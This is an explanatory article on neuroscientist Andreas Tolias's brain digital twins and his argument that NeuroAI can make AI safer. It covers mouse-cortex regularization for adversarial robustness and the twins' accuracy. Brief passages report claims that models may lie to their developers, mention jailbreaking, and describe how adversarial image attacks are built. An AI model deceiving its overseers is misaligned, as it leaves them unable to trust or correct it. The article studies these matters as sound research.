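# Andreas Tolias on brain digital twins and NeuroAI as a route to AI safety

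## Tolias's argument that studying brains can make AI safer

Andreas Tolias is a neuroscientist at Stanford University who builds digital twins of the brain, which are neural networks that predict how particular neurons in an animal's visual system will respond to a picture or a film. He works in NeuroAI, which uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to study the brain. Most of his research concerns how animals see. Since 2024 he has also publicly connected this research to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm, and he co-authored the roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024).

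Before moving to Stanford in about 2024, Tolias worked at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, where he set up and ran the Center for Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence. He also began work there on MICrONS, a project that mapped the wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. He is now a co-founding director of the Enigma Project. His Simons Foundation profile, *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D*, gives one aim of his work as AI that is "smarter, more efficient, and inherently interpretable". Interpretable here means people can explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings.

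Enigma aims to build a foundation model of the brain, a model trained on a large and varied dataset that researchers can then adapt to new animals or tasks with little further data. According to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*, the team trains transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with about a billion parameters. The training data combine what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does. Stanford's list of possible uses covers basic neuroscience, neurological disorders, brain-computer interfaces and AI that learns more like a brain, but not safety.

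### Twins, biases and adversarial examples

Stanford Medicine (2025) likens a digital twin to a flight simulator. Tolias and his collaborators recorded the visual cortex of mice while the mice watched film clips, and trained a network on the recordings. The network could then predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos and images. This kind of twin reproduces the relation between input and response, not the brain's physical parts. It is valuable because a lab might get an hour or two of recording from a living animal, while an accurate model, Tolias told Stanford Medicine, "means you can do a lot more experiments".

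The second term is inductive bias. Suppose two functions, f and g, both label every training image correctly but disagree about other images. The training data don't favour either one. A learning system's inductive bias is everything apart from the data that makes it learn f rather than g, including the network's architecture and learning rule. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network may learn to detect grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. A system with a stronger bias towards shape might have learned to recognize cows from the same photographs.

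An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, often imperceptibly to people, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker usually takes an image x and searches for a change δ, no larger than a small bound ε, that makes the model's error on x + δ as large as possible. Tolias told Ramirez (2021), a host of Baylor's student podcast, that AI systems were easy to fool about a banana or an apple in ways that would be "like a joke" to a person. A robust system, by contrast, keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered.

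### The argument, step by step

Tolias has not set out his case in one piece. Its first half comes from Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, a perspective article in the journal *Neuron* that he wrote with Fabian Sinz, Xaq Pitkow, Jacob Reimer and Matthias Bethge. The second half comes from interviews he gave in 2024 and 2025. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

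1. Two systems with identical training data can generalize differently, and their inductive biases account for the difference.
2. Brains have better biases than artificial networks. They cope with drastic changes in what the senses deliver, while networks often rely on patterns that hold only in their training data.
3. Neuroscience can pass some of these biases to machines by constraining a network's architecture and its representations, meaning the internal activity that an input produces.
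4. Developers are building very capable AI without a scientific theory of how it works, and that is dangerous.
5. Scientists can compare a digital twin of a brain with an artificial network, and the comparison could supply the missing theory.
6. AI that shares the brain's biases, or that people understand through such a theory, would therefore be safer.

The step from brain recordings to better biases is the most concrete. Researchers show an animal many images, record the responses, and work out which images its brain treats as alike. They can then train a network with a penalty whenever its internal responses group the images differently. Tolias and his colleagues tried this with mouse visual cortex in 2019. This step leaves a gap, because Sinz and colleagues count the learning rule among the causes of inductive bias but hope to use neuroscience to constrain representations and architecture.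 Recordings from an adult mouse reflect what it has already learned, and it is not obvious how much researchers can infer from them about its learning rule.

Tolias's explanation of why brains have good biases also suggests that those biases may not help with every task. He told Ramirez that evolution had millions of years to perfect vision, because an animal that mistook a tiger for food did not survive, whereas people have played Go for only about 3,000 years. He used this to explain what he called Moravec's paradox, that seeing and walking are easy for people and hard for machines, while the reverse is true of Go. If that is right, brain data should help most with perception and movement. But much of the current worry about AI concerns systems that write, plan and deceive, and data from a mouse's visual cortex seems unlikely to help with those. Tolias did hope that the brain's principles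 of learning would transfer to very different material, such as DNA sequences, but he called this a long-term vision that might take decades.

### How the 2019 claim stands in 2026

Sinz and colleagues wrote that artificial networks "still lag behind brains in their ability to generalize to new situations". That was a fair description of the image classifiers of 2019, but it no longer holds for AI in general, since large models now handle a wide range of problems they weren't specifically trained on. In 2021 Tolias remarked that a machine needs thousands of examples to learn what an apple is. This is also outdated, since current models can often learn a new concept from a few examples, although only after training on far more data than any child encounters.

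The progress also did not come mainly from copying brains. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist and prominent advocate of NeuroAI, called transformers "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI" because they bear so little resemblance to anything he expects to find in a brain (Middlebrooks, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, 2024). The neuroscientist David Sussillo described the "divergent paths" of neuroscience and AI in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026).

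The remaining part of the 2019 claim is narrower, covering only how much data a network needs and how it behaves when someone deliberately tries to fool it. That behavior still matters for safety, and a more capable model is not automatically more robust.

### What Tolias has said about safety

By 2024 Tolias had shifted his emphasis from the limits of AI to the gaps in people's understanding of it. He explained this most fully in an interview published as *Kenneth Harris and Andreas Tolias explain how artificial intelligence has informed their neuroscience research* (Middlebrooks, 2024). He was impressed that his Tesla could drive itself for hours, but said that nobody understood its neural network "in a classical scientific way". He saw "some danger here", referring to AI in general rather than its use in neuroscience. He compared AI to the first steam engines, which engineers built before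 anyone had worked out thermodynamics. He said they "used to blow up all the time" and became safe only after people began to measure and explain temperature and pressure. He added that AI may be going through the same phase.

The analogy shows that Tolias wants a science that comes after the machine and makes it controllable. It is less clear that this science has to come from studying brains, since people learned to control steam engines without studying horses.

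He returned to the theme in "The digital brain", a 16 July 2025 episode of *Lab Notes*, the podcast of the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle that took part in MICrONS. The presenters talk between short clips of Tolias, and the statements reported here come from his clips. He says that AI is not well grounded in a scientific theory of intelligence and is "more like a brute force engineering", driven by money and a race. He says there is evidence that models "will lie to us". He also lists "jailbreaking" among the things models do, though the word normally refers to users tricking a model into dropping its restrictions. He says people may already have built something "super intelligent", "but we do not understand how it works", and that by comparing brains and machines "we can bring science to intelligence".

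Amity Addrisi, one of the presenters, makes the most direct connection between these ideas and safety. Addrisi says that projects like MICrONS could help people understand powerful AI models, and that this would "significantly enhance the safety of these systems". Addrisi also reports that Tolias believes the brain has a "code", and that AI trained on it could become more interpretable and so more trustworthy. That may well be a fair summary of a longer conversation, but in this episode Tolias implies the final step of the argument, from understanding to safety, and Addrisi states it explicitly.

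Tolias also makes a claim about capability, saying that if researchers could combine neural activity with the advances in AI, the result could be "a nuclear fuel for AI". Using brain data to make AI much more powerful would not in itself make it safer, and Tolias himself says the problem is that capability has already outpaced understanding. Metamorphic, a company whose founding team includes people who worked on MICrONS and Enigma, is also pursuing the idea by training foundation models on neural data to develop "new approaches to intelligence". The company's description of itself does not mention Tolias.

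### Can one black box explain another?

A digital twin is difficult to use as a source of theory because it is itself a deep network. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London whom Middlebrooks interviewed together with Tolias, said he prefers older mathematical tools because he knows exactly what they do. When a deep network finds a solution, he does not really understand how it works, and he wondered whether the same might always be true of the brain. Tolias largely accepted this description. His approach puts prediction first, and he called it "a hope" that understanding will follow.

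Tolias had an example of an opaque model leading to an explanation that people can follow. A neuron in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, responds mainly to one small patch of the visual field, and whatever surrounds the patch strengthens or weakens the response. Earlier experimenters had found a particular relationship between centre and surround. Tolias's team used a predictive network to synthesize images that would drive the neurons, found a different relationship, and checked it in living animals. They then built a simpler model to explain the effect, based on how a brain might combine what it sees with expectations drawn from natural scenes. But this was an explanation of vision, and Tolias listed the tools for looking inside networks among the things neuroscience was borrowing from AI. His safety argument requires neuroscience to contribute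 something to AI in return.

Harris also said that for a network to count as a good model of a brain, scientists would have to disturb the activity in each and find that the effects spread in matching ways. He did not think anyone had yet done this. Showing that the two represent information similarly would not be enough. His standard matters for any comparison between a twin and an AI system, because two networks can give similar responses but compute them quite differently.

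A deeper objection is that the brain may have no simple principles to apply to AI. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) argues that brains, like artificial networks, may learn by brute-force fitting to enormous numbers of observations. If this is right, "brute force" does not separate AI from natural intelligence, and a perfect digital twin might be as hard to summarize as a language model. Harris thought the question was open. He said that planetary motion looked hopelessly complicated until Kepler and Newton explained it, but that nobody has found a similar simplification for the genome's 20,000 genes.

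### What he has left unsaid

Tolias has said very little in public about which values an AI system should have or who should control it. TWIML's *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence with Andreas Tolias* (2020), a summary of his hour-long appearance on a machine-learning podcast, mentions inductive bias and interpretability but not safety. Foresight Institute's *Andreas Tolias*, the abstract of his seminar for a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, describes running limitless experiments on digital twins and doesn't mention AI safety either. His nearest role to governance is his place on the 2025 Anticipation Committee of GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy. GESDA's *Andreas Tolias* lists that role but doesn't mention any views on policy.

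Tolias has been open about not knowing how quickly AI will advance. In October 2024 he told Middlebrooks that some days he woke up thinking "Oh my God, this is it", and other days he thought not much was going to change. He thought then that companies were running short of training data and that recent models were only a little better than their predecessors. Nine months later he was talking about machines that may surpass people. He has not said how long the neuroscience would take, which is a problem for an argument that assumes AI is moving faster than the science.

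### Three separate claims

Tolias's argument combines three claims that could be true or false independently. One is that brain data make AI more robust. Researchers can test this fairly directly by training two networks that differ only in whether they learned from neural recordings, corrupting or attacking their inputs, and comparing how many errors each makes.

Another claim is that brain-informed AI is easier to interpret. Robustness does not show this, since a network could acquire a mouse's tolerance for noisy images and remain as opaque as before. A fair test would measure whether people can explain or predict the brain-informed network's behaviour better than that of an ordinary network with the same abilities.

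The most important claim for safety, and the hardest to test, is that either improvement makes AI better aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers and users intend. A robust system with bad goals would pursue them more reliably. Interpretability has a better chance of helping, because developers who could read a model's internal workings might catch it lying. They would still have to know how to correct it and be willing to do so. The inductive biases that Tolias admires in brains don't guarantee alignment either, since people have them and still often lie to one another.

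## Training image classifiers to resemble mouse visual cortex

Tolias's group tested the robustness claim directly in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019). The group recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice looking at photographs. They then penalized image classifiers for grouping the photographs differently from the way the neurons' responses did, a method called neural regularization. The classifiers became much more accurate on noisy images and slightly harder to fool with adversarial examples. Another laboratory later got much the same gains without using mouse recordings.

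### From a mouse's neurons to a training target

Each mouse had its head fixed above a treadmill and was shown greyscale photographs, for half a second at a time, from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. The researchers showed 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each, and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time. They chose mice because genetic tools make recording on this scale possible, although a mouse's vision is less sophisticated than a primate's.

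A neuron rarely responds to the same picture in the same way twice. The repeated photographs let the team measure how reliable each neuron was and give the erratic ones less weight. For the other 5,000 photographs, they had only one noisy response per neuron, so they trained a small network to predict the responses from the photograph and the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed. This network was a simple, early digital twin, and its predictions replaced the recordings in the main experiment.

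To compare two photographs, the team listed every neuron's predicted response to each one, subtracted the average response, scaled each list to length 1 and took the dot product. The result is the pair's representational similarity, which runs from 1 (the same pattern of activity) through 0 (unrelated patterns) to −1 (opposite patterns). The predictive network made these values much less noisy. For the repeated photographs, averaging over presentations gives a more reliable value, which correlated at 0.39 with similarities from single presentations and at 0.73 with similarities from the predictive network. The final target averaged eight recording sessions and covered about 12.5 million pairs of photographs.

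### The penalty

The classifier was ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. Its task was CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Training minimized the loss

L = L_task + α · L_similarity

Here L_task is the ordinary classification error and α sets how much the brain data count. For each pair of photographs that the mice had seen,

L_similarity = [arctanh(S_CNN) − arctanh(S_neural)]²

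S_neural is the similarity from the mouse data, and S_CNN is the same quantity computed from the classifier's features. Suppose the classifier represents two photographs as nearly alike, with S_CNN = 0.9, while S_neural = 0.5. Arctanh(0.9) is about 1.47 and arctanh(0.5) is about 0.55, so the penalty is the square of their difference, about 0.85. The same gap of 0.4 between values of 0.5 and 0.1 would give a penalty of only about 0.20, because arctanh stretches the two ends of the scale. The penalty is therefore largest when one system represents two pictures as almost identical and the other doesn't.

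Training alternated between labeling CIFAR-10 images and grouping pairs of ImageNet photographs as the mice did. It also determined which of five network layers to match to the mouse data, usually a single early one.

### What the mouse data changed

The team then added random noise to the test images. At the highest noise level, the ordinary network classified about 20% of them correctly and the neurally regularized network about 50%, though the regularized network was slightly less accurate on clean images.

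To test whether any extra target would have had the same effect, the researchers shuffled the mouse similarities so that they no longer matched the right pairs. In a separate run, they used similarities from a layer of VGG-19, an ordinary image classifier. Both targets helped somewhat, but less than the real mouse data. The raw recordings, without the predictive network, gave no comparable gain, so the experiment worked only because the group already had a decent digital twin.

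The gain against adversarial attacks was much smaller. For each of 1,000 test images, the team searched for the smallest change that would make the network mislabel it. They measured each change by its L-infinity norm, the largest change to any one pixel. The table gives the medians on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

| Training | Median change needed to fool the network | In steps of 1/255 |
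|---|---|---|
| No extra target | 0.0025 | 0.6 |
| VGG-19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.7 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.8 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 | 7.4 |

The mouse data raised the median size of a successful attack by about a third, but shuffled data alone produced more than half of that rise. The adversarially trained network withstood changes more than eight times larger. The median attack on the mouse-regularized network was smaller than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

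Li and colleagues acknowledged the gap but pointed out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and targets only one measure of the size of a change to an image, so it often does worse on other measures, while their method helped on several. They suggested combining the two methods.

The standard test today is RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, which on CIFAR-10 may change each pixel by up to 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the top network's accuracy as 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. A network that typically fails at less than 1/255 would probably get almost nothing right on this test. Adversarial training does lower accuracy on clean images. The defended networks in Bunzel's survey scored on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on these images than undefended networks of the same or similar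 design, depending on the benchmark. A brain-based method that avoided this loss would be valuable, but it would first have to come close to adversarial training in robustness.

### Monkeys, and other laboratories

In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), Safarani, Nix and colleagues, again including Tolias, applied the idea to macaques using a different method. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques and trained one network both to classify images and to predict the neurons' responses to them. Both tasks used the same early layers, so what the network learned about the neurons could also affect its classifications.

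The network trained with monkey data beat the ordinary network on nine of 14 kinds of image corruption that it had not seen in training. It did better on noise, blur and digital distortions such as pixelation, but not on weather effects such as snow and fog. Shuffled monkey data gave no benefit, so the gain can be attributed to the real neural data more clearly than in the mouse experiment. Versions of the network that predicted the neurons' responses better also tended to be more robust.

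Other laboratories have reported related effects. Safarani and colleagues describe two earlier studies: Ruth Fong and colleagues got better classifiers by using human brain scans to guide training, and Callie Federer and colleagues used macaque V1 data to make networks less sensitive to wrong labels. Joel Dapello and colleagues built a simulated V1 into the front of a network. In 2022 they reported that matching a network to macaque inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area, improved its adversarial robustness (cited in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, 2024). *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) describes another defence inspired by neuroscience that needs no adversarial examples in training. Some groups copy the randomness of neurons instead. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that noisy responses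 protect both visual and auditory networks, and *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) continues this work. Randomness needs careful testing, though, because it can disrupt an attacking program without removing the weakness, and an attacker who averages over the noise may still succeed.

### Was it the brain, or just blur?

In 2019 Li and colleagues did not know which aspect of the mouse data had helped, and they called this the most important question. Tolias's group gave a partial answer in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023). They proposed that training with the mouse data had made the network rely on broad patterns of light and dark (low spatial frequencies) and ignore fine detail. Random noise and the adversarial image changes that fool ordinary networks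 consist largely of fine detail.

They tested this with hybrid images, which combined the broad patterns of one picture with the fine detail of another from a different class. The mouse-regularized network was more likely than the ordinary one to classify these images by their broad patterns. The team also added a fixed blur to the input of an ordinary network, without using brain data, and this made it about as robust as a group of published defences. Mouse brain data is well suited to training networks to rely on broad patterns because mice have poor eyesight. The team estimated from published measurements that a mouse V1 neuron responds best to about 2.7 light-dark cycles across one of the experiment's images, compared with 16.3 for a monkey neuron in the macaque study.

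The monkey-trained network showed a much weaker preference for broad patterns, so blur explains less of its gain. Safarani and colleagues had already found that a change in frequency preference could not fully account for it. Their network also seemed to emphasize edges and the eye-catching parts of a scene, though they stressed that this was only a correlation. But its gain against attacks was smaller too. In the 2023 tests, the average change needed to fool the network rose from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255 with monkey data, and from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255 with mouse data. (These attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, so the numbers aren't comparable with those of 2019.)

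Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, trained classifiers without mouse data. They first compared the V1 similarities with a simpler measure, how alike two photographs are pixel by pixel, and found a correlation of 0.83. They then kept the 2019 loss function but replaced S_neural with pixel similarity. This helped against random noise and one kind of attack, but not against attacks designed on another network and then used on this one.

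Attias and colleagues got better results with a cruder target based on a threshold, usually 0.8. At that threshold, the target was 1 if the pixel similarity of two photographs was above 0.8, −1 if it was below −0.8, and 0 otherwise. A pair with a similarity of 0.85 therefore counts as practically the same picture, and a pair at 0.5 as unrelated. The network learns to treat very similar images as small variations of one another, which is roughly what resisting a small perturbation requires. The network trained with this target matched the mouse-regularized network on random noise and on both kinds of attack. As few as 100 photographs were enough for a meaningful gain.

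This shows that the 2019 gain didn't depend on brain recordings. The mouse data did improve the network, but a few lines of arithmetic on the pixels would have worked as well. Tolias's group had hoped for something close to this. Li and colleagues wrote in 2019 that if they understood why the method worked, they might be able to train networks on the principle alone, without large-scale recordings. But the principle turned out to be so simple that an engineer could have found it without mouse data.

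V1 neurons respond to simple features such as oriented bars, so it isn't surprising that the similarities between their responses to images follow pixel similarity. Pixel similarity should be a much worse substitute in higher visual areas, which respond to more complex features. Attias and colleagues also tested only black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a network but can't inspect its weights, while Li and colleagues had used stronger attacks as well. Neither the pixel target nor the mouse target helped against SimBA, a black-box method that builds up an attack in many small steps.

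### Do brains resist adversarial images?

The approach assumes that brains have the robustness that networks lack. Li and colleagues reasoned that because an adversarial image looks the same to an observer as the original, the neural responses to the two are probably close as well. They didn't test this by recording responses to adversarial images.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested how much small, targeted image changes could disturb neural responses in a monkey. They recorded from 21 sites in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of vision that supports object recognition. They fitted a network to the recordings and used it to design the small image changes that should disturb each site most. They then showed the changed images to the monkey and refitted the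 network to the new responses, repeating this process for six days. They scored each site by how much its response changed relative to its normal variation across images, and scored the units of artificial networks in the same way.

The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network. But they were slightly more sensitive than the units of adversarially trained networks, and this comparison understates the sites' sensitivity because the team had to attack them through an imperfect model. People asked to spot the smallest changes to the pictures were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Somewhat larger changes could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its most preferred.

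Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that perception can be robust even if individual neurons aren't, and that Guo and colleagues had not tested whether the monkey itself was fooled. This is a good objection, but it also creates a problem for neural regularization. If robustness depends on how a whole population of neurons works together, similarities computed from a sample of them may not capture it.

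Studies of people suggest that human vision is robust, but less so than the 2019 argument assumed. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that images designed to fool networks also influenced people who saw them only briefly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People favoured the version that networks rated as more cat-like, but only by a few percentage points. An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and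 answers offered.

Attacks designed with a robust network have a much larger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design changes to animal pictures, and about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had very little effect.

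These changes were visible. Spread evenly, they would alter each colour value by about 8% of its range, and Guo and colleagues had warned that an attacker allowed to change an image that much can fool people by pasting in another object. But when Gaziv and colleagues blended in pictures of the target animal, using the same allowance, people weren't fooled, so the changes generated using the networks were more efficient. It still took about twice as much change to confuse people as it did to confuse the networks equally.

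Even the standard test has this problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered, and estimated from this small study that people get only about 90% right. In the remaining cases the attack had changed the picture so much that, for example, a "horse" no longer looked like one. The best network's 75% is therefore about 15 points below human performance on this test, rather than the 25 points it would be if people scored perfectly. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that reaching human level just by adding computing power to 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

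It is also unclear how closely robustness is related to resemblance to a brain. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* found that robust networks resemble macaque V1 more than ordinary ones do. In higher visual areas, however, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with macaque recordings and found them no closer to the brain than ordinary networks. The title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes a similar point about people. Engineers can therefore make networks robust without making them more brain-like. This doesn't rule out Tolias's claim, which requires brain-like networks to be robust, not the reverse.

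A digital twin can also be fragile. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examined networks that predict brain responses to images. Many predicted about equally well, but tiny adversarial changes to an image could disrupt their predictions. Models built on adversarially trained networks were considerably more stable. A twin's accuracy on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that it has captured whatever makes the brain robust.

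## How the digital twins of mouse visual cortex work and how accurate they are

Tolias's group used its 2019 twin mainly to remove noise from recordings. The group built a far more capable twin for MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. One of the project's main funders was IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA hoped researchers would improve machine learning by reverse-engineering the cortex's algorithms and using them to build systems that could learn a category from one example, sort unlabelled data into groups and pick out the objects in a scene.

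More than 150 scientists took part, according to Lab Manager. They recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos, then removed the tissue and imaged it with an electron microscope. The resulting map contains about 523 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. The team released it in April 2025. By then, AI systems could already do much of what IARPA had asked for.

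Mapping the tissue destroyed it, so researchers could not show the mouse any more pictures. With a digital twin, they can keep testing simulated versions of the same neurons.

### From a video to a predicted response

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, describe the twin. Tolias is the senior author. The mice ran on a treadmill with their heads fixed in front of a screen, and their neurons produced a protein that glows when a cell is active. A microscope measured the glow six or seven times a second. The twin takes in the video and the mouse's behaviour, and predicts each neuron's activity over time. It has four modules:

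1. The perspective module works out what reached the mouse's eye. It uses the position of the pupil to estimate where the eye was pointing, then traces rays of light back to the screen.
2. The modulation module tracks the mouse's state. It takes in running speed, pupil size and how fast the pupil is changing, because a neuron may respond differently to the same video when the mouse is alert.
3. The core extracts visual features, such as edges and movement, from short stretches of video. It also carries information forward from earlier moments and combines it with the output of the modulation module. All the neurons share one core, and it does most of the computation.
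4. The readout turns those features into the activity of one neuron. It has a position, which marks the part of the scene the neuron responds to, and a weight for each of the core's 512 features.

The last step is simple enough to write down. If h is the list of 512 feature values at the neuron's position, w its list of weights and b its baseline, the predicted response is

r = exp(h · w + b)

The exponential keeps the prediction above zero, since a neuron's response can't be negative. The team trained all four modules together to minimize the sum of r − y log r, where r is the predicted response and y is the recorded one. For a recorded response of 2, this loss is about 0.61 if the model predicts 2, 1.00 if it predicts 1, and 1.23 if it predicts 4.

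Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the model to see which mattered. Accuracy fell by 2.3% without the perspective module and 2.8% without the modulation module. Replacing the loss with ordinary squared error changed accuracy by 9.6%. They credit most of the improvement over earlier models to the larger training set.

### What a score of 0.65 means

Because neural responses are noisy, even a perfect model couldn't match every recording. The team therefore showed the test videos several times, averaged the responses and divided the model's correlation with that average by the best correlation any model could be expected to reach:

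CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

CC_abs is the ordinary correlation between the predicted and recorded averages. CC_max depends on the share of variation in the recorded average that comes from the video rather than leftover noise. If that share is two-thirds, CC_max is the square root of 2/3, or about 0.82. A model with a CC_abs of 0.57 would then score about 0.70.

A score of 1 would mean that the model had captured everything repeatable about the neuron's response to the video. Squaring the score gives a rough estimate of the fraction captured. A typical score for these twins is 0.65, which means they capture about 42% of the repeatable variation. That is good by the standards of the field. On data from an earlier study, the new design scored 25% to 46% higher than the previous best model of its kind. But the twins are still far from a copy of the visual cortex. The recordings also cover only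 excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, and the microscope was too slow to separate signals a few milliseconds apart.

### New mice and new kinds of stimulus

A single session gives about an hour of data before the mouse loses attention or the recording drifts. To get more, the team pooled more than 900 minutes of video responses from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice and trained one core on the combined data. They then froze this core and fitted only the other three modules to each new mouse.

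In four new mice, this method needed less than 30 minutes of recording to bring the median score above 0.65, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than 60 minutes. Needing less data mattered for the MICrONS mouse, because each of its 14 sessions had produced only 33 to 53 minutes of training data. With the shared core, the median scores for those sessions rose from a range of 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

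The harder test used out-of-distribution stimuli, which are kinds absent from the training data. The team trained the model only on natural videos, then tested it on still photographs, drifting patches of stripes, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and clouds of dots moving in various directions. The shared core helped on all of them. With the striped patches, a model using the core needed 16 minutes of natural video data from a new mouse to reach a median above 0.55, while a model trained from scratch needed over an hour. Tolias has called generalizing beyond the training distribution "the holy grail", according to SynBioBeta's *Digital Twins of Mouse Brains Could Rewrite Neuroscience*.

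The team also checked whether simulated neurons had the same preferences as the real ones, such as responding most to lines at a particular angle. The twin's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4° of the real value for the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference, and within 7° for the 43% with at least a moderate preference, even though the twin had not been trained on the test patterns. These figures leave out the neurons with weak preferences.

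These results support a limited kind of robustness. Stripes and dots are unfamiliar to the model, but nobody designed them to make it fail.

### Letting the twin choose the picture

In an "inception loop", researchers use the model to design a stimulus and then test it in the animal. Edgar Walker and colleagues, including Tolias, introduced the method in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They recorded neurons in mouse V1 and trained a network to predict the neurons' responses. They then picked one neuron and adjusted an image's pixels step by step to maximize that neuron's predicted response. The next day they showed the resulting image to the same mouse and recorded the same neuron.

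The images excited their target neurons more than the striped patches that textbooks describe as ideal for V1. Many contained corners, checkerboards and other more complicated shapes.

An inception loop is a stricter test than predicting responses to a fixed set of videos. Searching for the image with the largest predicted response is much like searching for an adversarial example, because both exploit whatever the network is sensitive to. If the network has quirks that the brain lacks, the search will tend to find them and produce an image that excites the simulated neuron but not the real one. Ordinary prediction tests can miss such differences. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict activity in monkeys equally well, but differed when researchers used them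 to design images to control how strongly neurons fired.

### What the twin revealed about wiring

Each neuron's 512 readout weights summarize what it responds to, and Wang and colleagues call them its "functional barcode". They trained the model without any anatomical information, then tested whether the barcodes could predict a neuron's anatomy. A simple classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron came from with 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. It identified which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to with 32% accuracy, where guessing would give 9%. Depth could explain some of the cell-type result, since cell types lie in different layers and the microscope's signal gets worse further down. But the barcodes still improved the predictions when the classifier was also given each neuron's depth.

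In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the twin to study how neurons connect. Neuroscientists already knew that neurons in V1 with similar responses are more likely to connect. Ding's team found the same pattern across layers and between visual areas. The twin let them separate what a neuron responds to from where in the scene it responds. After accounting for how close the neurons' branches ran to each other, they found that only the first predicted which neurons were connected.

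Their most relevant finding for AI was that recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, developed the same wiring rule when trained on a simple classification task. Cutting connections between similar units also did more damage than cutting random ones. This supports Tolias's belief that brains and machines share principles that scientists can find by comparing the two. But it gives engineers less to copy from the brain, because ordinary training had already produced the rule.

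### More data helped, but bigger models stopped helping

The Enigma Project plans to turn such twins into a foundation model of the brain. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), with Tolias again a senior author, tested how far that plan can get with more data and larger models. They used 323 recording sessions from 73 mice, with more than 2.3 million neurons and 150 billion neural tokens. A token is one measurement of one neuron's activity, so the total is about one to three hours of recording per neuron.

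OmniMouse is a transformer that does several tasks. The team hid part of the data and trained the model to predict it from the rest. Depending on what they hid, the model had to predict neurons' activity from the video, from their own past activity or from other neurons, or predict the mouse's behaviour from its brain activity. The table gives some of the results as single-trial correlations. Because these aren't corrected for noise, they can't be compared with the 2025 twin's scores, and this is part of the reason they are lower.

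| Parameters | Sessions used in training | Neurons, from past activity | Neurons, from past activity and video | Behaviour, from neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 1 million | 323 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 5 million | 323 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 20 million | 323 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 80 million | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 300 million | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

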